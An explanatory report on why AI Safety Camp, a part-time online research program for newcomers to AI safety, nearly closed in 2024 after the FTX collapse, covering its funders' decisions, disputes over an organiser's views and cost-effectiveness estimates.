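# AI Safety Camp's funding shortfall of 2023–2024 and its threatened closure

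## What is AI Safety Camp, and what did its organisers announce in January 2024?

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a part-time online program in which newcomers to AI safety work in teams on a project for about three months. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. Participants include students, early-career researchers and people with day jobs. The organisers run about one edition a year, and by December 2023 they counted 8 editions, 74 teams and 251 participants. In January 2024, when the ninth edition (AISC9) had just started, they announced that they had no money for a tenth.

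### How the camp began

The idea for the camp came from Linda Linsefors, who was looking for other AI safety researchers to work with. In November 2017 she went to a London conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. She was looking for a "multiplayer solution", as she and Remmelt Ellen later put it in *The first AI Safety Camp & onwards* (2018). She left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people to try doing research together. She met Ellen while staying on an acquaintance's couch. They set up a Facebook group and a sign-up form, and within a week they had an organising team. The team's proposal, *AI Safety Research Camp*, described the camp as an "on-ramp" for future researchers, in a field where few experts had time to train anyone.

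The first camp took place in Gran Canaria in April 2018. The organisers had planned a small pilot in a twelve-person apartment, but they received 32 applications and booked a whole hostel instead. Five teams prepared online for about six weeks and then spent ten days together. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and three individuals paid the total cost of €11,572.

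Most of the original organisers were exhausted afterwards, and some participants took over and ran the second camp near Prague that October. The organising team kept changing after that. According to AI Safety Camp's own statistics, Ellen is the only person who had a role in all of the first nine editions, and he only advised on the second. Linsefors is listed as an organiser of the first, eighth and ninth. The fourth edition, planned for Toronto in 2020, moved online, and the camp has mostly stayed online since, apart from a small invitation-only gathering near Prague in 2022. After the move online, the camp went from ten days to several months.

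### How an edition works

Mentors picked the topics in the sixth edition, in 2022. Since the eighth edition, in 2023, the camp has relied on research leads, who each propose a project, recruit a team through the camp, and then lead that team while doing a share of the work.

Linsefors gave the reasoning in the discussion under the January 2024 appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. MATS, a selective, full-time research program often compared with the camp, draws its mentors from a small pool of well-known researchers. The camp lets anyone with a project and some research experience apply to lead, so its pool of potential leads is much larger. She also thought that planning and leading one project is much easier than mentoring people in general. She raised the worry that inexperienced people end up leading other inexperienced people, and answered that the organisers require a written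 project plan, help to improve it, and oblige leads to take an active part in the work.

The organisers also had a practical reason for handing the interviews to research leads. Sorting applications from would-be team members had been the most time-consuming part of running the camp, and reviewers often could not tell who would suit a project that needed particular skills, whereas research leads usually can.

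For AISC9 the cycle began in September 2023, when Linsefors and Ellen published *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*. An applicant had to show previous research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier AI safety program. Everyone who applied by 6 October got at least one call about the proposal and comments on the document, and the organisers judged only the revised version, due on 3 November. They looked at four things:

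- how the project would reduce large-scale risks from AI if it succeeded
- whether a remote team could do it in three months
- what harm it might do, above all by making AI more capable faster than it made AI safer
- whether the applicant had the skills and time to see it through

Forty people applied to lead projects, and the organisers accepted 24. In November the organisers published the accepted plans in a second call, *AI Safety Camp 2024*, and prospective team members applied to individual projects. The leads had until 22 December to choose their teams. After an opening weekend on 13–14 January, each team met weekly, and its members worked at least five hours a week. One member of each team coordinated, scheduling meetings and following up on tasks. The edition closed with the *AI Safety Camp final presentations*, ten-minute talks on Zoom scheduled for the last weekend of April. Some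 teams continue after that, though the organisers advise against promising this at the start.

### The two streams

Ellen and Linsefors disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) can be made safe, and they designed the program to include both views. Ellen believes nobody can make it safe over the long term, so he wants projects that restrict its development. Linsefors thinks alignment, meaning getting such a system to pursue what people intend, is probably possible, but she is not sure. She thinks the field needs more time either way, so she was glad to have Ellen's projects in the camp.

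Each could accept projects without the other's consent. Ellen's stream, "To not build uncontrollable AI", had 4 of the 29 projects offered for AISC9. One recruited lawyers and coders to restrict "AI data laundering", and another assessed campaigns to message members of Congress. Linsefors's stream, "Everything else", had the other 25. Many of those were technical, such as attempts to work out what happens inside a language model or to define mathematically what makes something an agent.

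Linsefors deliberately set a low bar. She accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a coherent account of how it could reduce risk, and no large downside. She thought that the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of yet, and that people find such things by following their own ideas. She added that participants are adults who can read a project plan and decide for themselves. She turned down about a fifth of the proposals in her stream, and Ellen turned down about a third in his. The organisers conceded in their fundraising that they would have liked to be more selective, and that as volunteers they had settled for good enough.

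### The funding case of December 2023

The camp had depended on grants. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page, it had received $290,000 from the Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, $180,000 from EA Funds, and $130,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The EA Funds money came from its Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supports AI safety among other work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants in periodic rounds, mostly of money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The largest funder of AI safety work at the time was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

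By late 2023 the FTX money was frozen, no grantmaker was paying the organisers' salaries, and Ellen and Linsefors were running AISC9 as volunteers. The edition was described as "without funds", but it still had $99K from SFF that could only be used for stipends. Participants and research leads could receive $1,000 or $1,500 each.

On 12 December 2023 Ellen posted a funding case for the tenth edition. The fundraiser was on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, where AI Safety Camp told donors that their donations would determine whether the tenth edition ran or the camp went "indefinitely on hold". The organisers offered two example budgets, both with salaries of $7K per person per month.

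| | Budget version | Normal version |
|---|---|---|
| Software and similar | $2K | $2K |
| Organisers | 2 people × 4 months × $7K = $56K | 3 people × 6 months × $7K = $126K |
| Stipends | none | 40 leads × $1.5K + 125 team members × $1K = $185K |
| Total | $58K | $313K |

Stipends account for most of the gap between the two versions. Another $70K was for additional organiser time, which would have covered a third staff member and support for the teams while they worked. On the $58K budget, the organisers would have done the minimum needed to start the edition, then left the teams to work alone, and would have had no time to evaluate or improve the camp. The stipend figure also depends on a guess that the number of leads would grow from 24 at AISC9 to 40. For funding between the two totals, the organisers promised a version in between. They also said that with funding they could expand Ellen's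 stream from 4 projects to 15.

### The appeal of 24 January 2024

Six weeks later the fundraiser was far short of either budget, and on 24 January Ellen posted the appeal. It opened, "We have no personal runway left to do this again," meaning that the organisers had no savings left to live on. Without funding, there would be no tenth edition and they would have to find other work. Ellen warned that a program is hard to restart once its organisers have moved on, so closing would likely be permanent.

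He then listed the contributions so far. A private donor had given €5K after reading the funding case, and five more donors had pledged a total of $7K on Manifund. The site returns all pledges to a project if they do not reach its minimum by the close of the fundraiser. The camp's minimum was $28K, so it needed another $21K in pledges to receive the $7K. The €5K was not at risk because it had been given outside the site.

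Ellen used the rest of the announcement to make a short case for donating. He quoted a preliminary estimate of the camp's cost per new researcher, taken from an assessment the organisers had commissioned. He asked readers to spread the word, because most people were surprised to hear that the camp had no money. He also reported that AISC9 had started productively, with 130 participants working on 26 projects.

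That figure of 130 does not match the 159 participants Linsefors reported three months later, in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* (29 April 2024). Neither organiser explained the difference, but they probably counted different people as participants. According to the camp's statistics, 156 people were accepted onto teams, 122 joined and 108 stayed to the end, not counting the 24 research leads. None of these figures, with or without the leads, gives exactly 130 or 159. The organisers also noted that they had counted outside collaborators separately the year before, but not for AISC9. Late growth is a less likely explanation, because the teams shrank during the edition. Linsefors's claim that AISC9 was the largest camp so far holds on either count, since the eighth edition had 117 people even with its leads and outside collaborators included.

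### What $28K would have bought

At $7K per person per month, $28K pays two organisers for two months. That is half of what the cheaper budget allots to salaries, and it leaves nothing for software. Ellen wrote that at this level they "may be able" to run a minimal edition, in which the organisers would help the research leads get started in the first two and a half months and leave the rest to them. An ordinary cycle runs from planning in August to the last talks in April.

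When a commenter asked what the camp really cost to run, Linsefors replied that the $28K minimum was not a budget. She thought Ellen had picked that figure in the hope that more money would arrive through other channels, and about $5.5K had by then. If they raised $28K and nothing more, she said, they would try to run something roughly like another edition, and she would probably quit after that.

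Her reason was personal finances. If the camp paid her enough to live frugally for the rest of the year, she could return to organise the next one, and would probably do other AI safety work in the meantime. If it paid less, she would need another main income and could not promise to be available. She could not name the exact threshold because it depended partly on her partner's income, which was also uncertain. Four person-months between two people would have given her about $14K.

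The camp might have survived losing an organiser, since participants had taken it over in 2018 when the first team was worn out. But Ellen had stayed on as an adviser then, and in 2024 both organisers were talking about leaving. Linsefors was unsure whether anyone could replace her. The job requires both organising skill and knowledge of AI safety, and most people who have both are busy. A newcomer would also need more hours to do the same work than two people who had already run the camp together.

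## Why did the camp run out of money?

The camp lost the use of its savings after FTX went bankrupt, and no large funder then replaced the money. The loss is fairly easy to document, but it is harder to establish why no large funder made up for it, because many funders had less to give at about the same time that some grantmakers came to think less of the camp. A fund that is short of cash turns down projects it would have paid for a year earlier, so a refusal alone does not show which reason applied.

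### The frozen FTX money

FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to the EA Forum's figures, the FTX Future Fund had supplied almost half of what the camp's three main funders had given by July 2022.

Clawback also put money already in the bank at risk. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate collects what it can and divides it among the people the company owed. US law lets the estate demand back some payments made before the collapse, including those the company made while insolvent without getting something of similar value in return. These can include donations, even if the charity did nothing wrong, and having spent the money on good works is not a sure defence. A small organisation that spent an FTX grant on salaries could end up owing money it no longer had.

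The organisers were cautious and set money aside. In *Funding case*, their December 2023 appeal, they reported freezing $255K to cover clawback claims. They also reported freezing a year of salary for three staff in June 2023. These are probably the same money, since three people for twelve months at $7K a month, the rate in the camp's later budgets, comes to $252K. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Ellen and Linsefors kept working without pay.

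Other grantees had the same problem. BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risk, returned all its FTX money. Effective Ventures, the legal home of EA Funds, paid the estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation. The organisers' fear was therefore reasonable, although there may never have been a claim against the camp.

By May 2024 the estate was doing much better than expected. Fortune's *FTX customers will get their money back and more* (2024) reported that it had recovered as much as $16.3 billion and owed customers about $11 billion. The recovery did not cancel any claims against grantees, but the deadline for filing them came in November 2024. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a grantee should be safe if the estate had not sued by then and the grantee had not agreed to extend the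 deadline. Grantees outside the United States may have to wait longer, and one commenter in New Zealand was still waiting out a six-year limit there.

What happened to the camp's $255K is less clear. A month after the deadline, Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* listed a surplus of about $21K from past editions and did not mention the frozen money. Ellen was asking for as little as $15K to keep the organisers available, which would be strange if the camp had just become free to spend the $255K. Most likely the camp had paid the money back or still did not feel safe spending it.

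That left the $99K from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the camp could spend only on stipends. Without that restriction, it would have covered the cheaper $58K budget with $41K to spare. It is unclear where the restriction came from. SFF lists only one grant to the camp before 2025, $130,000 from the second half of 2021, and describes it as general support. Either the $99K was what remained of that grant and somebody added the condition later, or the money reached the camp in a way the list doesn't show.

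The freeze is enough to explain the immediate crisis, since $255K would have paid for four editions on the cheaper budget, but not why no new grant arrived in the following year. The camp had never had steady income. Ellen recalled that the organisers got by on very little in some years and suddenly received a large grant in others. Even without the bankruptcy, they would have needed another large grant before long.

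### Less money to go round

The Future Fund had committed about $160 million in grants when Beckstead and colleagues announced their departure in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*. Many of the projects it had supported, or might have supported, then turned to the remaining funders.

LTFF felt this quickly. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, a report on the fund's grants, described the squeeze from the inside:

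- Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023.
- The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022. Had it used the new bar earlier that year, it would have turned down 28% of the grants it made.
- By July 2023 it had $993K in reserve, about one month's spending, and wanted at least $10 million for the coming year.
- It had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that were above even the new bar.

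The number of possible large funders for a project like the camp had shrunk to three, and one of them had helped fund another. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of LTFF's funding in 2022, and LTFF was trying to become more independent of it.

But the shortage varied between funders. The grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) total about $18 million for its two rounds of 2022 and about $31 million for its two rounds of 2023, though not all of that went to AI safety. In the second round of 2023, MATS received $345,000, plus $97,000 for its London branch, and PIBBSS, a research fellowship, received $186,000. The camp received nothing from SFF in either year. SFF, at least, had money for training new researchers, so the camp must have missed out partly because of what people thought of it or how it applied.

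### LTFF and SFF

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had supported the camp before, giving $85,000 in 2021 for a virtual and a physical camp (LTFF, *May 2021*, 2021). Ellen considers the third and fourth editions, which ran just before that grant, the camp's worst.

Oliver Habryka, one of LTFF's managers, explained his later recommendation against funding the camp in a January 2024 discussion under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. He had evaluated an application that he thought was for the 2023 virtual edition. Because the camp now depended so much on its research leads, he mostly judged the leads and their teams directly, and he was unexcited about almost all of them. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few.

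He had no complaint about LTFF's earlier grants to the camp. He thought the camp's past results were a poor guide to its future because the leads looked markedly worse to him than in previous years. If he was right, that is a good reason to set the track record aside. But this judgment rests on one person's reading of the proposals, and he did not name the projects or say what was wrong with them.

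LTFF did pay for part of the edition that Habryka thought he had recommended against. Bergal and colleagues list a grant of $72,500 to Ellen, decided in December 2022, to "cover participant stipends for AI Safety Camp Virtual 2023". Habryka may have been outvoted, or he may have opposed a request for salaries while the fund agreed to stipends. He may also have had the wrong edition in mind, since he qualified his account with "I think". The entry doesn't list an evaluator or reasons, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

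The same list includes grants for work that began at the sixth edition, in 2022. In May of that year, LTFF gave $125,000 to Lucius Bushnaq and two others to study whether neural networks divide into parts with separate functions (modularity), and $10,000 for a project on using language models as research tools. These grants are slightly at odds with Habryka's remark that he expected much less of "post-2021 camps". They would fit better if he mainly meant the editions run by research leads, which started in 2023.

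Linsefors answered him a year later, in the discussion under Ellen's fundraiser for the eleventh edition. She did not want to dismiss his judgement, but she stressed that it was one person's opinion, and that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most of what others in the field do. The camp had always hosted a wide range of projects, and she guessed that the new format had led him to look harder at individual ones, or that this batch was less to his taste. She argued that the same openness had let in both the projects he disliked and the few he liked. She also pointed out that he had turned against funding the camp just as money for the whole field dropped.

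Her point about timing is fair. LTFF had raised its bar so far that a camp of unchanged quality could have passed in early 2022 and failed a year later. But Habryka said the quality had fallen, and nobody seems to have compared research leads from different years in a way that could test this.

Habryka's opinion may have counted at SFF as well. The organisers wrote in *Funding case* that the same person had evaluated them at both SFF and LTFF in the last round, and Ellen's January 2024 reply to Habryka makes clear that he was that person. He had been too busy for a full answer, but guessed that he was "not currently super interested" in most of the projects, or in Ellen's stream. SFF draws on several advisers, so his view may not have decided the result there, but the two funds' decisions were not entirely independent.

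### Open Philanthropy

In the comments on *Funding case*, Ellen wrote that the camp had mostly not applied to Open Philanthropy because it did not fit the grant programs, which funded things such as university-based courses and programs that select "highly talented" young people. He said the camp had sent one brief application in early 2023, asking Open Philanthropy to replace the camp's FTX money. Open Philanthropy declined, as it did with at least one other organisation that he knew of.

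He gave two further reasons. He had heard that another organisation had to choose research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked in order to get its money, which he and Linsefors were not prepared to do. He had also criticised Open Philanthropy online for supporting companies trying to build AGI. He stood by the criticism but admitted it had been "quite in your face", and he could imagine the staff did not like it.

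The only public statement from the funders' side came in January 2025, when Eli, who led Open Philanthropy's field-building team, wrote that he had evaluated the camp in the past and that Open Philanthropy had decided not to fund it. He was responding to a suggestion that the camp's leaders had made themselves untouchable by joining protests against AI companies. He wrote that the protests had played no part in the decision, and that he thought such involvement was quite unlikely ever to be a major factor by itself for a training program.

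The two accounts are compatible, but they do not address the same points. Eli ruled out one reason without giving the real one. He did not say which application he meant or address Ellen's online criticism. Ellen's idea that the criticism hurt the camp is only a guess about other people's feelings. The poor fit with the grant programs is more plausible, since the camp has no university affiliation and deliberately sets a low bar.

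### The dispute over Ellen's arguments

Ellen has argued publicly that AGI cannot be made safe. He reasons that a more intelligent system needs more components, and that the possible interactions among those components and with the world multiply faster than the components themselves. Some of the resulting effects will help the components persist and spread, so something like natural selection will favour them. Any control system can detect and correct only part of what happens, while selection can act on all of it. Ellen therefore expects harmful effects to prevail eventually, even if the designers do everything right. Much of this argument comes from Forrest Landry, a former Pentagon engineer whose essays Ellen posted to the field's forums.

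In January 2024 a commenter named Thomas asked, under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, why Ellen kept posting Landry's work. He was about 90% sure it was crankery, and he cited Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who had used the same word. One of the posts had a score of −46. Thomas said he was not attacking Ellen's character. He worried that someone who could not tell good research from bad was helping to run a research program, and that some of the camp's projects were about Landry's argument.

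Ellen replied that votes and reputations are a poor way to judge a technical argument, and that insiders who dismiss outside work at a glance create an echo chamber. Anders Sandberg, a researcher Ellen often worked with, had spent six hours discussing the argument with Landry. Ellen thought that even a 5% chance of the argument being right deserved attention, because it would mean that alignment efforts cannot succeed. He conceded that he should not have shared some of the posts, which were unpolished and explained the reasoning badly. Thomas answered that he had to rely on either his own judgement or other people's. He did not understand the reply Ellen had once written to Christiano. He was not going to read Landry's work, which might have explained it, because it was difficult and he still thought it was almost certainly crankery.

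Linsefors answered that the argument mattered little to the camp, since she chose most of the projects and Ellen's belief only affected his own stream. Bushnaq, who had taken part in 2022 and was the private donor who gave the €5K, agreed with the critics about Ellen's writing but not with their conclusion about the camp. Ellen had been posting "cranky technical stuff" during his edition too, he wrote, and "the program was still fantastic". This is a strong reply to the claim that Ellen's views must spoil the camp, but a weaker one to the worry about project selection, because mentors had picked the topics in Bushnaq's year.

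By early 2025 the objections were sharper and more personal. Habryka wrote that Ellen was the main reason he did not support the camp, and that otherwise he would consider filling the funding gap himself. He called the aim of stopping AI "pretty reasonable and good", but complained that Ellen kept making incomprehensible arguments, stated wrong things with great confidence, and did not take in the hours of feedback that people had given him. Habryka added that several people he knew of had hesitated to join the camp because of Ellen, and that people close to it thought it had got worse. Another past participant thought Ellen's campaigning against AI art and AI development was enough to make the camp probably a net negative.

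Ellen replied that Habryka had passed judgement without saying which argument was wrong, and that he hoped people would discuss their differences before judging. He was working with Sandberg and two mathematicians to express a core part of the argument mathematically, and was curious how Habryka would respond. Linsefors said that Ellen had not accepted any project she would have rejected, and asked Habryka how the camp had got worse. Bushnaq wrote that Ellen had argued with him energetically and in good faith. He still thought Ellen was wrong, but had given up arguing because neither was making progress. He had heard only good things about the recent editions and preferred to keep supporting the camp.

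These later statements are not good evidence of the reasons for the funding decisions of 2022 and 2023. When Habryka explained his LTFF recommendation in January 2024, he talked about the research leads and did not mention Ellen's arguments. His earlier guess did include a lack of interest in Ellen's stream, but that is a view about projects. Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also suggest that the views in the later statements had not yet shut Ellen out. In the second half of 2022, SFF recommended $170,000 for Landry's "Technical Alignment Impossibility Proofs", and in early 2023 it recommended $274,000 for the research group of Roman Yampolskiy, who also works with Ellen on the limits of control. SFF was therefore funding the research that Thomas called crankery during a period when it gave the camp nothing.

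### Who asked for the money

The organisers took some of the blame. They wrote in *Funding case* that they had spent little time networking or explaining their views to funders, and that this had "led to the current situation".

Nearly all of that work fell to Ellen. Linsefors said in early 2025 that she does not write grant applications, because of several bad experiences. She said the last was in 2021, when she and a colleague applied to LTFF for money to run another organisation, AI Safety Support. According to her, the committee did not like her personally and agreed to pay her colleague's salary but not hers. She left the field for a year afterwards. Without LTFF's side, her account is evidence of why she stopped applying, but not of why the fund decided as it did. As a result, the camp depended on Ellen, the organiser with the most public critics, to make its case to funders.

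In January 2025 a former participant who had founded effective altruism and AI safety groups in Hungary published an analysis of why the camp struggled to raise money. He thought its track record was excellent and suggested other reasons for the trouble. Donors could not fund the technical projects without also funding the advocacy, and Ellen's public stances made some of them nervous. The stipends made the budget look large, the bar for research leads was probably too low, and many people misunderstood the camp's purpose. He had no grantmaking experience and presented the analysis as an attempt to imagine what donors were thinking. He had to correct his claim that funding the camp would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy, which was the claim that Eli answered.

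The organisers rejected most of his remedies. Ellen did not want separate budgets for each stream, because they might split the organisers into factions and because each organiser spent at least half their time on work for the whole program. Linsefors wanted evidence that changes would bring in money before restructuring anything. She was sure of only one obstacle, Ellen's image. But she wrote that there would be no camp without him, since he was the only organiser who had stayed throughout. Donors who worried about their reputations could give anonymously, and some already had.

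The same author warned donors not to copy one another. He had talked to dozens of people at conferences who liked the camp, did not know why it lacked funding, and took the lack of funding as a sign that it was worse than they had thought. If enough people reason this way, a project can stay unfunded without anyone having a good reason. Thomas had reasoned similarly in January 2024, when he saw a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing and asked whether anybody had written that reason down. Austin Chen of Manifund gave $1,000 to the next fundraiser but held back from giving much more, partly because he was "quite confused" about why other donors were not keen.

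A donor in that position had less evidence than it seemed. Habryka had evaluated the camp for both LTFF and SFF, and Open Philanthropy had never published its reasons. In a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Bushnaq argued that a lack of funding was not strong evidence against a project. One person who agreed with him had "made a different call on AISC", but thought that with so few funders left after FTX's collapse, failing to get a grant was weak evidence about a project's quality either way.

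## Was the camp worth saving?

The camp was probably worth saving on the smaller budget of $58K, because it needed to bring only one or two extra people into AI safety research to compare well with other uses of the money. The case for the full $313K budget was weaker. Most of the evidence comes from an assessment the organisers paid for and comments by former participants, and much of it concerns editions before 2023, when the camp ran differently.

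### Arb Research's assessment

By December 2023 the organisers had hired Arb Research, a small research consultancy, for $10K to find out what the camp had achieved. Holton and Yagudin published the result, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, in the same week as the January appeal.

Arb's two directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both taken part in the camp and had friends there. The camp lists Arb among the organisations that grew out of it, and the assessment gives Leech as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced. Sam Holton, who had no connection to the camp, did the main investigation, and the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the draft.

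Holton and Yagudin treat a field's output as the product of four things: how many researchers it has, how hard they work, how productive they are, and how well they are matched to projects. The last three have upper limits, and a short program probably can't change them for long. Holton and Yagudin therefore focused on the number of researchers, and tried to count the people who do AI safety research but would not have without the camp.

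A survey of past participants from all editions of the camp got 24 replies, about 10% of the total. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going.

People with strong opinions are the most likely to answer a survey, so Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but something afterwards, not counting their camp project or its follow-ups. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people (7.9% of the 101) who plausibly changed course because of the camp.

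From this, Holton estimated with 70% confidence that a similar camp would turn 5–10% of its participants into new researchers. With only 8 cases out of 101, random variation alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

### The cost of a new researcher

The assessment turns the conversion rate into a price with a simple formula:

cost per new researcher = yearly budget ÷ (conversion rate × 100 participants)

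Holton and Yagudin rounded the organisers' two budgets to $60K and $300K and combined each with both ends of the 5–10% range. The bottom row below uses the same formula with the assessment's lowest rate, 1.6%, which assumes the four survey respondents were the only converts among all 249 participants.

| Conversion rate | $60K budget | $300K budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6K | $30K |
| 5% | $12K | $60K |
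| 1.6% | $37.5K | $187.5K |

The January appeal quoted only the middle two of Arb's four results, as "$12k-$30k". Ellen took that range from the assessment's own summary, but it is misleading because it mixes two versions of the camp. The $12K figure combines the cheap budget with the low rate, and the $30K figure combines the expensive budget with the high rate. The cheap version would cost $6K–$12K per new researcher and the full version $30K–$60K.

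The 1.6% rate is almost certainly too low, because it assumes the camp converted nobody who ignored the survey. Arb's career search found 8 plausible cases in three editions. But the figures for the cheap budget may be too optimistic. The 101 people came from three editions, about 34 from each, while the formula assumes 100 participants a year. Nobody knows whether a bigger camp with less support for its teams would convert the same share.

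The full version is good value only if the extra money, mostly for stipends, makes the camp work better. In the comments on *We don't want to post again "This might be the last AI Safety Camp"* (2025), Linsefors calculated that stipends made up 76% of the budget for a fully funded eleventh edition. Chris Leong, who led a project in the tenth, wrote that the stipend reduced money worries and left more attention for the work. Tristan Williams, who led one in the ninth, thought it was reasonable to doubt whether stipends made sense. The organisers have not published a comparison of participants who did and did not receive stipends.

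### What the estimate leaves out

Holton and Yagudin counted publications without trying to judge the quality of the research, and a publication on AI in general counted as much as one on safety. Their method also misses people who went into policy or founded organisations without publishing. In the comments on Arb Research's assessment, Ryan Kidd of MATS pointed out another omission. He thought the field was mainly short of people who could lead good projects, and both MATS and the camp had helped people learn to do that.

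The estimate may also count people who would have joined the field anyway, because the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety. Excluding those with earlier research experience partly corrects for this, but a beginner could also have found another way in.

Jan Kulveit, another commenter, thought the editions differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate as one program. Holton shared this concern, so he put more trust in the data from editions 4 to 6, which were all virtual. Leech added that the result probably does not generalise to other editions. This matters for the 2024 decision because data from before the research-lead format cannot show whether Habryka was right about a drop in quality.

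Losing established mentors may not have mattered much, though the evidence is thin. For *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), Charlie Steiner interviewed people from earlier editions and concluded that mentors had been useful but not crucial. Steiner was less sure what would happen once mentors began choosing the projects, since teams might get better topics but be less enthusiastic about them.

Finally, the assessment assumes that the camp does no harm. Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, worried that the advocacy projects in Ellen's stream could make people in AI safety look careless or uninformed, and that newcomers might not realise how unusual the stream's views were. Ellen replied that he had kept each project narrow. For instance, he let the project on messaging Congress go ahead only if its lead could recruit people with expertise in policy communication. Barnett still thought the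 camp was likely good on net.

### The comparison with training grants

Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with LTFF grants that pay people to build their skills, which cost an average of $53K for a year. They argued that even if every such grant produced a researcher who would not otherwise have become one, the camp's cost per new researcher would be similar or lower.

That holds for the $60K budget. To match $53K per researcher, a camp of that size needs to produce 1.1 new researchers from 100 participants, and even the 1.6% rate gives more than that. The full $300K camp needs 5.7, which is near the bottom of Holton's range, so it meets the benchmark at the middle of the range but not at the low end.

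The comparison is rough and could be off in either direction. Training grants are unlikely to succeed every time, so their real cost per new researcher is probably higher than $53K. But that figure is a yearly rate, and a six-month grant would cost half as much. Someone who has spent a few hours a week at the camp for three months may also need a training grant before they can do research full-time, in which case the camp adds to the cost of the grant instead of replacing it. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged that programs at different career stages complement each other.

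They also warned that new researchers do not help much if the field lacks the money to employ them. Holton still guessed that producing researchers was more valuable than giving established ones more money, partly because newcomers might find jobs in government or industry. But in 2023 LTFF was already holding back grants it wanted to make. In December 2024 the organisers wrote, in Ellen's fundraiser for the eleventh edition, that the bottlenecks had shifted to funding salaries and managing organisations. They argued for keeping the camp running cheaply in case demand for researchers rose again.

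A discussion in the comments showed how much these estimates depend on their assumptions. A reader asked how the camp compared with other programs in quality-adjusted years of research, a scale the Center for AI Safety had used. Holton assumed that each $30K produced a researcher who would do the equivalent of ten full years of work, which comes to 333 years per $1 million. Joel Becker replied that the scale discounts future work by 20% a year and values a research engineer at a tenth of a research scientist. The discount alone reduces ten years to about 4.5. Holton then guessed that half the recruits would become scientists, ignored the rest, and got about 75 years per $1 million. The estimate had fallen by more than three quarters in under eight hours, without any new information about the camp. A three-year delay before people entered the field would halve it again.

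### The comparison with MATS

Thomas Kwa, the commenter who had objected to Landry's essays, also wrote the most detailed criticism of the program, in a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. He argued that MATS had improved steadily and was now more prestigious. The strongest candidates could also join the Astra fellowship or go straight to residencies at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he thought the camp should not expect to attract the best people. If so, he added, it might also be a poor use of mentors' time.

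Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average, and said this was deliberate. She thought the MATS approach could not be expanded to the hundreds of other people worth mentoring. She argued that anyone who thinks only MATS-style programs should exist must believe both that only top talent matters and that these programs never reject anyone worth accepting. She called the second belief "kind of insane".

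Kidd's comments support her point about selection. He wrote that MATS accepted about 15% of applicants and rejected many who were very proficient. Some people also go from the camp to MATS. One left a job, spent four months learning and working on a camp project, attended two rounds of MATS, and then found funding for independent research. Another commenter pointed out that MATS asks applicants about previous research experience, which they have to get elsewhere first.

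But a donor who accepts that MATS's selection is imperfect could still prefer it, if they think the people it misses would achieve less than the same money could achieve elsewhere. Linsefors had a better argument in the camp's format, since people with jobs can join a part-time online program but often cannot join MATS. The worry about mentors' time also mostly disappears, because research leads get extra help with projects they already want to do.

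Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in the 2021–22 edition, thought the camp had less total impact than MATS but was "probably about ~50x cheaper" and clearly worth continuing. He saw it as an early educational program for people testing whether the field suited them. William Kiely multiplied the appeal's figure of $12K–$30K per new researcher by 50, got $600K–$1.5 million for MATS, and asked whether that could be right.

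Linsefors guessed that Hobbhahn had meant the cost per participant. The camp cost $600 to $3,000 per person, and she thought MATS cost around $50K, including stipends. That makes MATS 17 to 83 times as expensive per participant, so a factor of 50 is reasonable, though it doesn't measure results. At $50K each, MATS could not match the appeal's $12K–$30K per new researcher even if none of its participants would otherwise have entered the field. Kidd said that much of MATS's value comes from speeding up people who might have entered anyway, which Arb's measure doesn't count.

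### Papers and follow-on grants

Kwa also complained that all but two of the papers the camp listed were from 2021 or earlier. One of the two was in a second-tier journal and the other in a conference workshop. He counted 52 participants in the previous edition and thought the rate of publication was poor.

Bushnaq replied that the list had only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had hardly fallen. Linsefors said that the list covered only work done at the camp, but that most of the camp's value came from what people learned there and did later. Ellen said that the organisers did not push teams towards prestigious journals, and that the camp had about 50 research outputs, counting blog posts.

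Kwa answered that peer review is at least a basic check that work is new and clearly explained. He looked at one camp post in his own area and judged it slightly weaker than a post of his that had taken nine person-weeks. He estimated that the camp team had spent 24 person-weeks on theirs. A team member estimated 12 to 15, and said the team were beginners who had spent much of that time learning.

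Ellen suggested a fairer test, saying it would be worrying if papers, grants and jobs had declined in later editions. His December 2024 fundraiser lists the grants that camp projects later received, so readers can carry out part of this test.

| Edition | Follow-on grants |
|---|---|
| 1 | $30K |
| 3 | $240K |
| 4 | $5K |
| 5 | $49K |
| 6 | $135K |
| 7 | $305K |
| 8 | $594K |
| 9 | $20K |

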